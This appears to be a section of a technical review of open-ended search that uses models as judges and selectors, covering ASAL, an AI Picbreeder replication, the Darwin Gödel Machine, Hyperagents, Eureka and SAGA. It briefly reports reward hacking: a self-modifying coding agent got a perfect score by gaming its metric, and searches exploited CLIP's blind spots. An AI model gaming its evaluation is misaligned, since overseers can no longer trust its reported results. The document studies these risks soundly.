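Supporters of model judges argue that the models' judgements, though imperfect, are better than the available formulas. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier attempts to reward novelty or curiosity with a formula, which often produced results that satisfied the formula but missed its purpose. A search that rewards novelty, for example, may generate endless trivial variations. People recognise interesting things without being able to define them, and a language model has learned from a great deal of text in which people describe what interests or bores them.

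A judge that makes large errors can still be useful for selection. Suppose that candidates' quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's errors have the same standard deviation. A perfect judge choosing the best of 1,000 candidates would on average pick one 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The error-prone judge's pick would average 2.3 above it, which is about 70% of the possible gain over a random choice, though the judge would overestimate the gain as 4.6. This assumes that the errors are random noise, and it fails if the search can find phrases that fool the judge.

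Bradley and colleagues tested one alternative directly by scoring texts with embeddings instead of a model's answers. They compared the two kinds of feedback in four pairs of otherwise identical searches. Although each search contributed only five texts, human readers gave the model-judged texts a higher combined score for quality and variety in all four pairs. The differences ranged from 0.11 to 0.42, on a scale where QDAIF averaged 0.77 in the main study. OMNI's main experiments provide weaker support on this point because neither random choice nor learning progress is meant to measure interest.

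Proponents also suggest ways to make the judge harder to fool. Bradley and colleagues suggest combining several models, in the hope that they have different blind spots. The pool of four models in the mathematics study matched the spread of human opinion better than any single model, although adding more models tended to make the match worse. Żatuchin's results are less encouraging, because a vote among the models would not remove a preference they all share.

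Zhang and colleagues propose collecting human ratings throughout a search and using them to retrain the model of interestingness. This would let people regularly correct the criterion, but it would also require some of the labour that the model was meant to save. The results on mathematics problems suggest that people should rate the candidates the search produces, because agreement on human-written examples did not carry over to those candidates.

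## Image-and-text models as selectors of simulations and pictures

The field of artificial life studies life, including forms that never existed on Earth, by simulating it on computers. Researchers give a small world simple rules, then search through many versions of the rules for lifelike behaviour such as flocking, growth or self-copying.

Nobody has a good formula for "lifelike", so researchers have mostly chosen simulation rules by intuition and looked at the results. An image-and-text model can replace some of this inspection with a score. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the internet so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. CLIP embeds one frame of the simulation's video, and code measures how close this embedding is to that of a phrase or another frame. An evolutionary search can use the similarity as its fitness. Unlike the language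 models that judged stories and training tasks, CLIP produces no explanation for a score.

### Three objectives

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ASAL method. The parameters θ set a simulation's starting state, its rules and how code draws it. Let *I*(θ, *T*) be the embedding of the picture that simulation θ shows after *T* steps, and let *a* · *b* be the similarity of two embeddings, scaled so that identical pictures have a similarity of 1.

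ASAL can search for a simulation that matches a description. The designer writes a phrase, or several phrases for different moments, and the search looks for

θ* = arg max_θ mean_T [ *I*(θ, *T*) · *t*(*T*) ],

where *t*(*T*) is the embedding of the phrase for step *T*.

ASAL can also search for a simulation that keeps producing something new:

θ* = arg min_θ mean_T [ max_{T′<T} *I*(θ, *T*) · *I*(θ, *T*′) ].

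For each picture, the code finds the highest similarity to any earlier picture in the same run. The search selects for runs where the average of these values is low, so a simulation that freezes or repeats itself scores badly. For example, suppose the code samples four pictures, and the highest similarity is 0.9 for the second and 0.8 for the third. If the fourth looks exactly like the first, its highest similarity is 1, and the average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.9. If the fourth's highest similarity is 0.7 instead, the average falls to 0.8.

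The remaining objective spreads a whole set of simulations across the space of possible ones:

{θ₀*, …, θₙ*} = arg min mean_{θ,T} [ max_{θ′≠θ} *I*(θ, *T*) · *I*(θ′, *T*) ].

Here the code compares each simulation with the most similar other one in the set. The goal resembles that of MAP-Elites, but distances between CLIP embeddings, rather than features chosen by a designer, determine which differences the search preserves.

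### The worlds and what the searches found

Kumar and colleagues applied these objectives to five kinds of world.

| World | What it contains | What the search changes | Main objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boids | 128 bird-like shapes that steer by their nearest neighbours | The neural network that steers them | Description, spread |
| Particle Life | 5,000 particles of six types | How strongly each type attracts or repels the others | Description |
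| Life-like cellular automata, including the Game of Life | A grid of cells that are on or off | The rule that switches cells | Continued novelty |
| Lenia | A smooth version of the Game of Life | 45 settings of the rule and 3,072 of the starting pattern | Description, spread |
| Neural cellular automata | A grid in which a neural network updates every cell | The network's weights | Sequence of descriptions |

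For single phrases, the search used Sep-CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws a batch of candidates around its current best guess and moves the guess towards those that scored well. It usually found a world whose final picture fitted the phrase. In Particle Life, "a caterpillar" appeared only with at least 1,000 particles. For the neural cellular automata, the team used gradient descent instead of evolution and gave the search a sequence of phrases. Given "one cell" followed by "two cells", the search found a rule under which a cell copies itself.

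The novelty objective needed no evolution either, because the life-like automata are few enough to test one by one. A cell is on or off and has between zero and eight neighbours that are on, which makes 18 cases. A rule assigns "on" or "off" to each case, so there are 2^18 = 262,144 rules. Conway's Game of Life, which people had singled out decades earlier for its endless variety, ranked in the top 5%. This is some evidence that the score tracks human interest, although the top 5% contains about 13,000 rules. The highest-scoring rules neither settled down nor became disordered.

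The search for a diverse set of simulations was closer to ordinary evolution. A genetic algorithm kept 8,192 simulations, made 32 copies with random changes in each round, and removed the 32 least distinctive. In Lenia, it found many new forms that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids, it rediscovered flocking and also found groups that snake and circle.

The team repeated this search with two substitutes for CLIP. DINOv2, a model trained on images without text, gave results that looked almost as varied as CLIP's, while comparing pixels directly gave much poorer results. The embedding clearly helped, but the researchers judged the pictures by eye and did not collect ratings from other people.

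### A model that proposes the next target

In ASAL a person writes the description. Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, had a second model write most of the descriptions. Their system, ASAL++, starts with a phrase from a person, such as "a caterpillar", and runs ASAL on it in Lenia. It then gives Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, the video of the best simulation and prompts it to propose a next stage of evolution that is interesting, lifelike and different from the past. Gemma's answer becomes the next target, and the search continues from the best simulation so far. The team ran eight such rounds from each of nine starting phrases.

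One version of the search optimised only for the newest phrase, which made the simulations jump between largely unrelated forms. The other tried to match the whole list in order in a single run. This gave more coherent sequences, such as a microbe that grows into clusters and then moves, but the search sometimes got stuck.

Baid and colleagues measured novelty as 1 minus each frame's similarity to the most similar earlier frame. Novelty averaged 0.052 in the newest-phrase version and 0.049 in the whole-list version, so a typical frame had a similarity of about 0.95 to an earlier one. Between the first round and the last, novelty rose by 0.009 (± 0.004) in the newest-phrase version and by 0.002 (± 0.004) in the whole-list version. The first round is ordinary ASAL, and the team interprets the 0.009 rise as an improvement on it. This is weak evidence, because the last simulation also received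 eight times as much optimisation.

Gemma's associations strongly influenced the targets. A run that began with "a pepperoni pizza" moved on to "pulsating bioluminescence", and one that began with "a flower" got the target "fragment" four times in a row. Baid and colleagues suspect that Gemma's training data links pictures of Lenia with biology. People wrote the instruction and the opening phrase, but they did not choose the targets after the first round.

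### Replacing the users of Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website, open from 2008 until about 2016, where visitors bred pictures together. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that a user picked appealing pictures from 15 candidates, the software bred a new generation from them, and the user could publish a favourite for others to continue. Nobody set a target, yet users found a skull, a butterfly and many other recognisable forms. When researchers later made the skull or the butterfly the goal of an automated search using the same algorithm, the search could not find it.

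Each picture comes from a small neural network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Mutation changes the network at random, so only the choice of parents guides the search.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt the site and put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in the users' place. One session goes as follows:

1. The agent looks at 100 pictures from a shared archive, including the top-rated, the newest, the most often continued and some random ones. It picks one to continue or starts from random networks.
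2. Code produces 15 pictures by random mutation, always including exact copies of the parents.
3. The agent picks one or more pictures as parents for the next 15, and can also adjust the strength of mutation.
4. After 20 generations, the agent publishes one picture and gives it a title.

Ten agents work in parallel. After every five publications, a fresh copy of the model rates some of the archived pictures from 1 to 5, and these ratings influence which pictures later agents see. The team ran each experiment six times, and each run of 2,000 sessions produced an archive of 2,000 pictures. For comparison, it had records of 9,758 pictures that people published on the original site, including their ancestry.

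Unlike users, the agents published almost immediately when they could choose when to publish, often with only minor variations, so the researchers fixed the session length at 20 generations. Users' sessions averaged 22 generations, although half lasted 11 or fewer.

The instructions gave each agent the goal of evolving pictures that "resemble familiar real-world objects", although Earle and colleagues describe the agents as having no explicit objective. The original users picked what appealed to them. This loose objective probably helped the agents on any measure that rewards recognisable objects.

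#### Four measures of an archive

Semantic recall measures how many familiar things the archive depicts. The team took 1,824 nouns from a research collection of everyday objects, then embedded them and every picture with SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP. Each noun is matched to its closest picture, and the score summarises how close these matches are. The paper describes the score as a distance but treats higher values as better, so the figures are best read as similarities.

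Visual coverage measures how widely the pictures are spread in an embedding space. Code picks 100 pictures that are as far apart as possible, then finds the smallest radius at which spheres centered on them contain the whole archive. This radius is the score, and it is small if every picture closely resembles one of the 100.

Semantic coverage applies the same procedure to text. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a one-sentence caption for each picture, and another model embeds the captions.

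Tree balance measures how evenly descendants are spread among the branches of the family tree of published pictures. It is low when agents keep returning to a few favourites. A high value is not necessarily good, because random choice produces a very balanced tree.

#### Results

The table shows the main results, averaged over the six runs. "Random choice" means that code made every selection at random. By default, an agent could see the current generation and the previous one.

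| Who selects | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model without memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, a quarter of choices random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
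| Model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

On semantic recall, people scored 0.009 above random choice and the default agents scored 0.007 above it, so the agents achieved most of the human gain. On visual coverage, people scored 0.069 above random choice and the default agents only 0.002, which is within the noise. The agents could steer towards recognisable objects, but their archives were no more varied than those of a random selector.

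Many archives contained dozens of near-identical foxes or fishbones. Mutation was random here, so the repetition came from the model's choices, whereas in the experiments by Gurkan and colleagues it came from a model that wrote mutations without any selection. The agents kept continuing the same few pictures, which fits the low tree balance. Without memory, the agents often published duplicates, and visual coverage fell well below that of random choice.

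One remedy, making a quarter of the choices random, raised both kinds of coverage without lowering recall, but higher proportions made the pictures less recognisable. Giving the agents more memory did not help consistently. Agents that could see the previous ten steps filled several archives with nearly photographic pictures of soda can tops.

Giving agents personalities raised coverage most. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,000 short character traits, such as "You act like a plumber searching for leaks in the visual pipes", and each session began with a trait drawn from a pool. A pool of ten gave no gain in visual coverage, because each personality kept to its own part of the archive. One that was looking for terracotta colours produced a long series of almost identical reddish squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent rarely found earlier pictures that suited its own personality and usually had to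 start from one that suited another. Earle and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain the wider coverage, but they have not tested this.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept favouring mushroom shapes. The smaller models drifted towards noisy patterns.

### What the measures leave out

Earle and colleagues think the human archive looks clearly more evocative and diverse than the agents' archives, but the measures capture only part of this difference. With 1,000 personalities, the agents nearly match people on recall and slightly exceed them on semantic coverage. However, 10% to 20% of the pictures in those archives are busy, mostly grey patterns that people cannot interpret. These patterns are almost absent under the other settings, and they raise the semantic coverage score because their captions vary so much.

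Coverage is also insensitive to repetition. After code has picked the 100 most distinct pictures, the radius depends only on how far the next most distinct picture is from them. An archive with 101 very different pictures and 1,899 near-copies of a fox could therefore score as high as one with 2,000 different pictures. An archive with 100 very different pictures and 1,900 exact copies of them would score zero.

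Semantic recall uses a fixed list of nouns, so a picture of something not on the list adds nothing to the score. This makes it an awkward measure for an experiment about unexpected discoveries, because the original Picbreeder became known for pictures that nobody had set out to make.

None of the measures records how large a step each user or agent took. One human line of published pictures went from a face to an eye to a frog on the way to a car. The corresponding agent line went through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so it reached the subject of cars almost at once and stayed with it.

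The measures also don't assess the networks that draw the pictures. Changing a single weight in the network behind a skull that people evolved can open the mouth or close an eye, whereas similar changes to a skull network trained directly by gradient descent wreck the picture. The agents' skull fell in between, since it changed smoothly but had no weight that controlled a recognisable feature. This comparison is only suggestive because it includes just one skull of each kind.

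### Whose idea of interesting

Kumar and colleagues use CLIP's embedding as a stand-in for a human observer, and they argue that what is novel in the embedding is also novel to a person. The evidence that CLIP's scores match human judgments is modest. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.4 between human ratings and CLIP's scores for how well generated artworks fitted their prompts. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found a similar correlation, 0.42, between CLIP scores and human ratings of quality. Correlations of this size account for less than a fifth of the variation in people's ratings. *Exposing Blindspots* also found that repeated editing of pictures lowered human quality ratings by 44% on average, while the CLIP score rose slightly.

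Larger models that directly compare pictures agree with people more often, but not reliably. Abdullahu and Grabner (2025), in *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, asked GPT-4o and groups of five people which of two everyday photographs was more interesting. The model agreed with the majority on 66% of pairs, and on 74% of pairs where at least four of the five people agreed. These figures exclude the 36% of pairs for which GPT-4o chose whichever photograph was shown second.

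Abdullahu and Grabner also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. On the 116 pairs that passed the order check, all eight versions gave identical answers. Personality prompts did change the Picbreeder archives, so a prompt that names a particular taste may alter a model's choices more than one that names a group of people. A search that uses demographic prompts to stand in for different groups of viewers would probably represent a single average viewer.

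Similarly, Miyazaki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation*, used random mutation to evolve moving soft robots made of square blocks. Gemma 3 picked the parents by judging which robot in each pair better fit a word such as "adorably", "weirdly" or "solemnly", and nine Japanese students did the same for comparison.

| Word | Agreement between the model and people on the same pairs |
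|---|---|
| Adorably | 43% |
| Weirdly | 62% |
| Solemnly | 56% |

Guessing would give 50%. With 90 pairs per word, chance produces deviations of about five points, so only "weirdly" stands out. Even for that word, one of the three students agreed with the model on only 43% of pairs. The students may also have disagreed with one another, which the experiment did not measure.

The evolved robots were more alike than these figures suggest. Both the students and the model selected bodies that spread wide open for "weirdly" and squarish ones for "solemnly", but the students' solemn robots were dense, while the model's were often hollow. For "adorably", people favoured shapes like animal faces and bodies, and the model favoured either small walking forms or bouncing blobs. A search can therefore end up near what people wanted even when the model's individual choices often differ from theirs, but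 the details will depend on how the model represents the word.

The designer can control the criterion more closely by describing it in words. Krol and McCormack (2026), in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, tested two ways for an artist to do this with a program that makes abstract line drawings. One way uses CLIP and a pair of opposite phrases, such as "good picture" and "bad picture". With *s*₁ and *s*₂ as the drawing's similarity to each phrase, the score is

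e^*s*₁ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂).

The opposite phrase reduces ambiguity, because "rich" alone could mean wealthy or full of detail. The other method gives a larger model two drawings and written instructions, then turns the model's choices into a ranking. The two methods matched the artist's own ranking of 100 drawings about equally well. The written instructions gave the artist more control, but the comparisons needed much more computing. Checking against the artist's ranking took 1,500 comparisons by hand, the kind of work these methods are meant to reduce.

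*Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules* argues that no single kind of "interesting diversity" is the true one, because what counts as interesting depends on who is looking and why. Matching one artist therefore does not settle which observer a search should follow in general. In experiments with a continuous version of the Game of Life, relying on a single embedding biased the discoveries. The designer of an ASAL search who chooses CLIP writes the formula but also adopts a notion of similarity learned from internet captions.

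### When one embedding both steers and scores the search

Many of these studies measured their results with the same model that had guided the search. ASAL's most novel automaton moves further through CLIP's embedding space than the Game of Life does, but the search had selected it by that measure. ASAL++ also uses CLIP both to guide the search and to measure novelty.

The Picbreeder replication is less circular, since Gemini selects the pictures and SigLIP 2 supplies two of the measures. But Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the captions for semantic coverage, the only one of the two coverage scores on which the agents did better than people. The ratings inside the archive are fully circular. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), the team's web article, shows the top-rated pictures from a run with a ten-step memory. All of them show the top of a soda can and have a perfect score of 5. Later agents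 saw these pictures among the top-rated ones when they chose what to continue.

A search can also find pictures that score well with an image-and-text model without showing what the text describes. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) used CMA-ES, a close relative of the algorithm in ASAL, to evolve images that CLIP matches with many captions they do not depict. ASAL's worlds probably offer some protection, because the rules of Lenia or Boids cannot produce arbitrary pixels. Kumar and colleagues left neural cellular automata out of the novelty search partly because they suspected that such a flexible world would not produce meaningful structure.

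A partial remedy is to score the results with a different model. Khajehabdollahi, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Expedition & Expansion*, did this in Flow Lenia, a version of Lenia that conserves the total amount of matter. Their search mostly makes random changes to the simulations that are most novel according to CLIP. At regular intervals, OpenAI's o4-mini looks at 25 of the archive's pictures and describes a pattern that might exist but has not yet appeared, and the search then runs 5,600 simulations to try to produce it. The researchers acknowledge that a search can inflate its novelty by exploiting CLIP, so they also measured diversity with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2.

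The method produced more diverse archives than random search, random mutation or novelty search alone, whether diversity was measured with CLIP or DINO. Patterns that came from o4-mini's descriptions also had disproportionately many descendants. The gain in diversity is unlikely to come only from quirks of CLIP, because it also appeared with DINO. This agreement is weaker evidence that a person would notice the difference, because DINO also learned from images and may share some of CLIP's blind spots.

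## Agents that edit their own improvement procedure or objective

In ASAL++, a model chose the targets of a search, but people wrote the formula that measured success. Other systems let a model change parts of the loop that designers normally fix in advance, such as the procedure that proposes changes, the rule that picks parents or the objective. The model writes none of the fitness criterion in the Darwin Gödel Machine and most of it in SAGA, with Hyperagents and Eureka in between.

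### A coding agent that edits its own code

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel Machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are infeasible for agents built on language models, because nobody can prove that a new tool will make a model better at its work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a rewrite helps.

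The candidates are coding agents, programs that give a language model tools and instructions for working on software. The language model itself never changes. The starting agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. Code picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
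3. The parent makes this improvement to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Code tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Each agent is therefore both a candidate and part of the variation operator. Promptbreeder had already evolved its mutation prompts, but it scored only the task prompts they produced. Here the team assumes that selecting for programming skill also selects for skill at self-modification, because editing an agent is a programming task.

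The parent-selection rule uses an agent's benchmark score α, between 0 and 1, and the number *n* of its children that can edit code. Its weight is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*),

and the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. An agent that scores 0.3 and has no children gets 0.12, so the code picks it slightly more often. If neither had children, the better agent would be about four times as likely to be chosen. The rule does not consider how good an agent's children are, so an agent that is unusually good at improving others gets no direct credit for it.

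#### Gains and ablations

The team ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent fixes problems that users reported in real Python projects, and in Polyglot, it writes programs in several languages. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best evolved agent solved half. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the share of solved tasks rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view selected lines and replace exact pieces of text. They also attempted a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt.

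The ablations removed one feature at a time. The Polyglot figures below come from the smaller set of tasks that the search used.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

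Without an archive, the system barely improved. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a search that always built on the best agent would have abandoned those lines. Self-modification also helped, but the SWE-bench score nearly doubled even when the starting agent made all the changes. Much of the gain therefore came from searching through agent designs.

Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gaps in the Polyglot column are probably not just luck. The SWE-bench comparison is less even because a full run cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

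The scores depend on models from 2024 and early 2025, so it matters more whether the evolved designs help other models. The best SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%, although the search had used an older model. The best Polyglot agent, tested with o3-mini during the search, raised two Claude models by only about one percentage point each. The team presents both results as evidence of generality, but the Polyglot result suggests some improvements are specific to the model used in the search.

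The prompt for diagnosing failures also included SWE-bench's private tests, although the agents could not see them while solving tasks. The team inspected the changes and found no stored answers. However, in a separate run that scored agents on a different fault, one variant earned a perfect score by gaming the metric instead of fixing the fault.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine works well only when the task is programming, because an agent that learns to write better poems does not become better at editing its own code. People had also written the machine's diagnostic step for programming, and the system could not change that step.

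A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that performs the task and one that modifies agents. Both parts can be edited, including the instructions for later edits. In the starting version, the modifying part receives only a one-line instruction to change any part of the code and the location of earlier results.

In the main experiments, the system could not change:

- the underlying language model;
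- the evaluator and the task data;
- the number of rounds;
- the parent-selection rule, which follows the earlier formula but replaces the constant 0.5 with the average score of the top three agents.

The team fixed these parts for safety, to prevent the system from gaming its evaluation and to keep the runs comparable.

On Polyglot, Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. The team then ran both systems on two other tasks at once. In paper review, an agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In reward design, it writes the function that rewards a simulated four-legged robot during training. The search used rewards for walking forward, but the final test required a reward for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table shows median test scores over five runs.

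| Version | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed modifying part | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents significantly outperformed every version except the one people had adapted to the new tasks. Editable improvement procedures can therefore save manual work, but the experiment does not show that they beat a designer's adaptation.

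The paper-review gain is also smaller than it looks. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly. During one run, a version that accepted 99% of papers still got 49% right, so the gain from about 50% to 71% is more informative.

#### Did the improvement procedure itself get better?

The team tested this by moving agents from these two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. It froze the modifying part, gave it 50 rounds to produce better graders, and measured the gain in accuracy. The original modifying part typically produced no gain. Agents from the earlier Hyperagents runs gained 0.630. Transferring only their modifying part produced a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the part that performs the task produced a gain of 0.100.

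This is good evidence that the earlier runs had improved the procedure for making changes. The transferred agents had written themselves a log of past scores and a memory of failed changes. But the new grader initially scored zero because of its answer format, which gave a considerable advantage to a modifying part that had already dealt with such failures.

Evidence that the gains build on one another is weaker. When the whole system could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with transferred agents reached 0.640 and runs from scratch reached 0.610, which was not a statistically significant difference. The team says that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. It also notes that the comparisons count rounds, although an evolved agent may use more model calls per round. It adds that paper review measures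 agreement with past conference decisions, which a model may have memorised, and that the robot experiments cover one robot and two tasks.

#### An editable rule for choosing parents

In a preliminary experiment in the appendix, agents could also edit the rule for selecting parents. The system started with random selection, and in each round the newest agent in the archive ran its own version of the rule to choose the next parents. The figures are averages of the test scores for paper review and reward design.

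| Parent selection | Test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-written rule | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the order is only suggestive. The changes themselves were more consistent. In all five runs, the system soon wrote a version of a standard rule for balancing known good options against untried ones:

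score + *c* × √(ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)),

where *N* is the total number of children in the archive, *n* is the number that this agent has produced, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. With 50 children in the archive and *c* = 1, an agent without children gets a bonus of 2.0, and an agent with nine gets 0.63. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency and explored more when progress stalled. The team suspects that this added complexity made the rules fragile.

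The evaluator still produced the scores, but agents now decided how those scores determined offspring. This mapping is part of the fitness criterion, since a rule could give a low-scoring agent many descendants. The evolved rules still favoured high scores, although the experiment did not require them to.

### Eureka and human-written measures of success

The reward-design task in *Hyperagents* builds on *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). In reinforcement learning, a robot's controller learns by trial and error to collect more reward, which is calculated by a program called the reward function. *Eureka* had GPT-4 write the reward functions and used a separate measure, written by people, to choose among them.

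Let *R* be a reward function, *A*(*R*) the controller that results from training with it, and *F* the human-written measure of success. Eureka searches for

*R** = arg max_*R* *F*(*A*(*R*)).

On 20 tasks with a pair of simulated hands, the function *F* records only success or failure, so it doesn't show what to improve in a controller that has never succeeded. A good function *R* gives partial credit for progress, such as moving the fingers closer to an object.

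GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot and its surroundings, then writes 16 reward functions per round. Each reward function is used to train a controller. Code scores the controllers with *F* and puts the best reward function into the next prompt, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. The record helps GPT-4 find parts that had no effect or outweighed the others. Each task had five independent runs of five rounds, so the search could try up to 400 reward functions.

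Eureka's reward functions matched or beat expert-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). This is strong evidence for model-written rewards on these benchmarks, especially since training used settings that others had tuned for the human rewards. However, the comparison measures success with *F*, which also guided the search, so it would not reveal any behaviour that *F* misses.

An example from Eureka shows why an outside measure is useful. While revising a reward for turning an object, GPT-4 added a term called an angular velocity penalty, which sounds like a penalty for spinning too fast. In the code, however, the penalty is greatest just above a threshold speed and almost disappears at higher speeds. Eureka keeps a reward only if the resulting controller does well on *F*, so a misleading name doesn't affect selection.

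As in AlphaEvolve's matrix search, the model writes an objective for learning or optimisation, and people write the objective for selection.

### SAGA and model-written objectives

Scientists often lack a reliable measure like *F*. A program can predict whether a molecule will kill bacteria, for example, but an optimiser may find molecules that exploit the program's errors or that no chemist could use. Researchers normally notice such problems in the results and add another objective. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGA, a system that automates this process.

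Users give SAGA a goal in words and, if they wish, some starting objectives. In each round of an outer loop, a planner proposes objectives and their weights. An implementer then looks for suitable methods on the web, writes scoring code and tests that it runs. An optimiser runs an inner loop to search for candidates that score well. By default, this is an evolutionary search in which a language model writes new candidates. An analyser reports what is wrong with the results, and the outer loop repeats with revised objectives.

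#### Designing an antibiotic

The goal in one test was to find new molecules that act against *E. coli*, are safe for human cells and differ from known antibiotics. The starting objectives covered predicted antibacterial activity, predicted toxicity and resemblance to existing drugs. The search began with molecules from a commercial database, and a language model combined them into new ones.

SAGA multiplies a molecule's scores together, so a very low score on one objective outweighs good scores on the others. A molecule that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three objectives gets 0.081, less than the 0.125 of a molecule that scores 0.5 on all three. The product does not penalize flaws that no objective measures. The inner loop, run alone with the starting objectives, found molecules with high predicted activity that looked much less like usable drugs.

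With the outer loop running automatically, the analyser reported that activity and drug-likeness were moving in opposite directions. It also found that many top molecules contained chemical groups that the body breaks down quickly, such as phenols and primary amines. The planner then proposed objectives for metabolic stability and drug-likeness, and the implementer wrote the code. Experts later judged the stability score correct. The new objectives shifted the search towards molecules with high predicted activity and better chemical properties.

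Du and colleagues judged the molecules with 11 computational measures that SAGA had no access to during the search. SAGA had more molecules pass all 11 than its inner loop alone or other language-model systems did. The new objectives also improved the results of REINVENT4, an existing program for generating molecules, so the benefit did not depend on SAGA's own optimiser.

The team then had 28 of the top molecules made and tested in the laboratory:

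- Four blocked more than 80% of bacterial growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre, in combination with a substance that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate.
- One of the four was effective at 16 micrograms per millilitre, but it harmed human cells at that dose.
- Only one had little effect on two human cell lines at its effective dose, which was 128 micrograms per millilitre. Its similarity to the closest known antibiotic was 0.28, below the usual limit of 0.4 for a new structure.

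That molecule is a starting point for further chemistry, and the team says it still needs to become more potent and better at entering bacteria. The tests confirm that the search can find an active new molecule, but they do not show that changing the objectives raised the success rate, because the team did not test molecules from a search with fixed objectives.

A second laboratory test gives more direct evidence about the objectives. SAGA designed small antibody-like proteins to bind PD-L1, a target in cancer treatment, and 3 of the 24 tested did so. SAGA's combined score separated these three from the rest (*p* = 0.03), but no standard measure did so on its own. This is encouraging evidence that the combined score was better than its parts, but it is limited because there were only three successes.

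#### Where people can intervene

SAGA has three modes. In co-pilot mode, scientists can accept or revise the planner's objectives and the analyser's reports. In semi-pilot mode, they comment only on the reports, and the planner decides how to respond. In autopilot mode, nobody intervenes during the search.

In the antibiotic test, chemists working in co-pilot mode pointed out that many molecules would be hard to make, and the next objectives addressed this. In semi-pilot mode, the system first gave more weight to antibacterial activity and left strict chemical requirements for later. In autopilot mode, it found the stability problem by itself.

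The implementer works without human approval in all three modes, so a chemist may agree that metabolic stability matters without checking whether the code measures it. Eureka could tolerate a misleading name like the one on its velocity penalty because it tested the result with *F*. In SAGA, the model-written score determines which molecules the search keeps, so such a mistake would matter more.

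### How much of the criterion each model sets

The table orders the systems by how much of the criterion the model writes.

| System | What the model can change | Outside measure | When the measure applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and working methods | Programming benchmarks | Every round |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the procedure for making changes and, in one experiment, parent selection | Benchmarks and human decisions | Every round |
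| Eureka | The reward that trains each controller | Human-written measure of success | Every round |
| SAGA | Objectives, their weights and the scoring code | Hidden measures and laboratory tests | After the search |

The order of Hyperagents and Eureka is debatable. Eureka's model writes a whole objective in the form of a reward function, but fixed code always keeps the reward function with the best result on *F*. A hyperagent writes no objective, but when it can edit parent selection, it can change how much the outside score counts in choosing parents.

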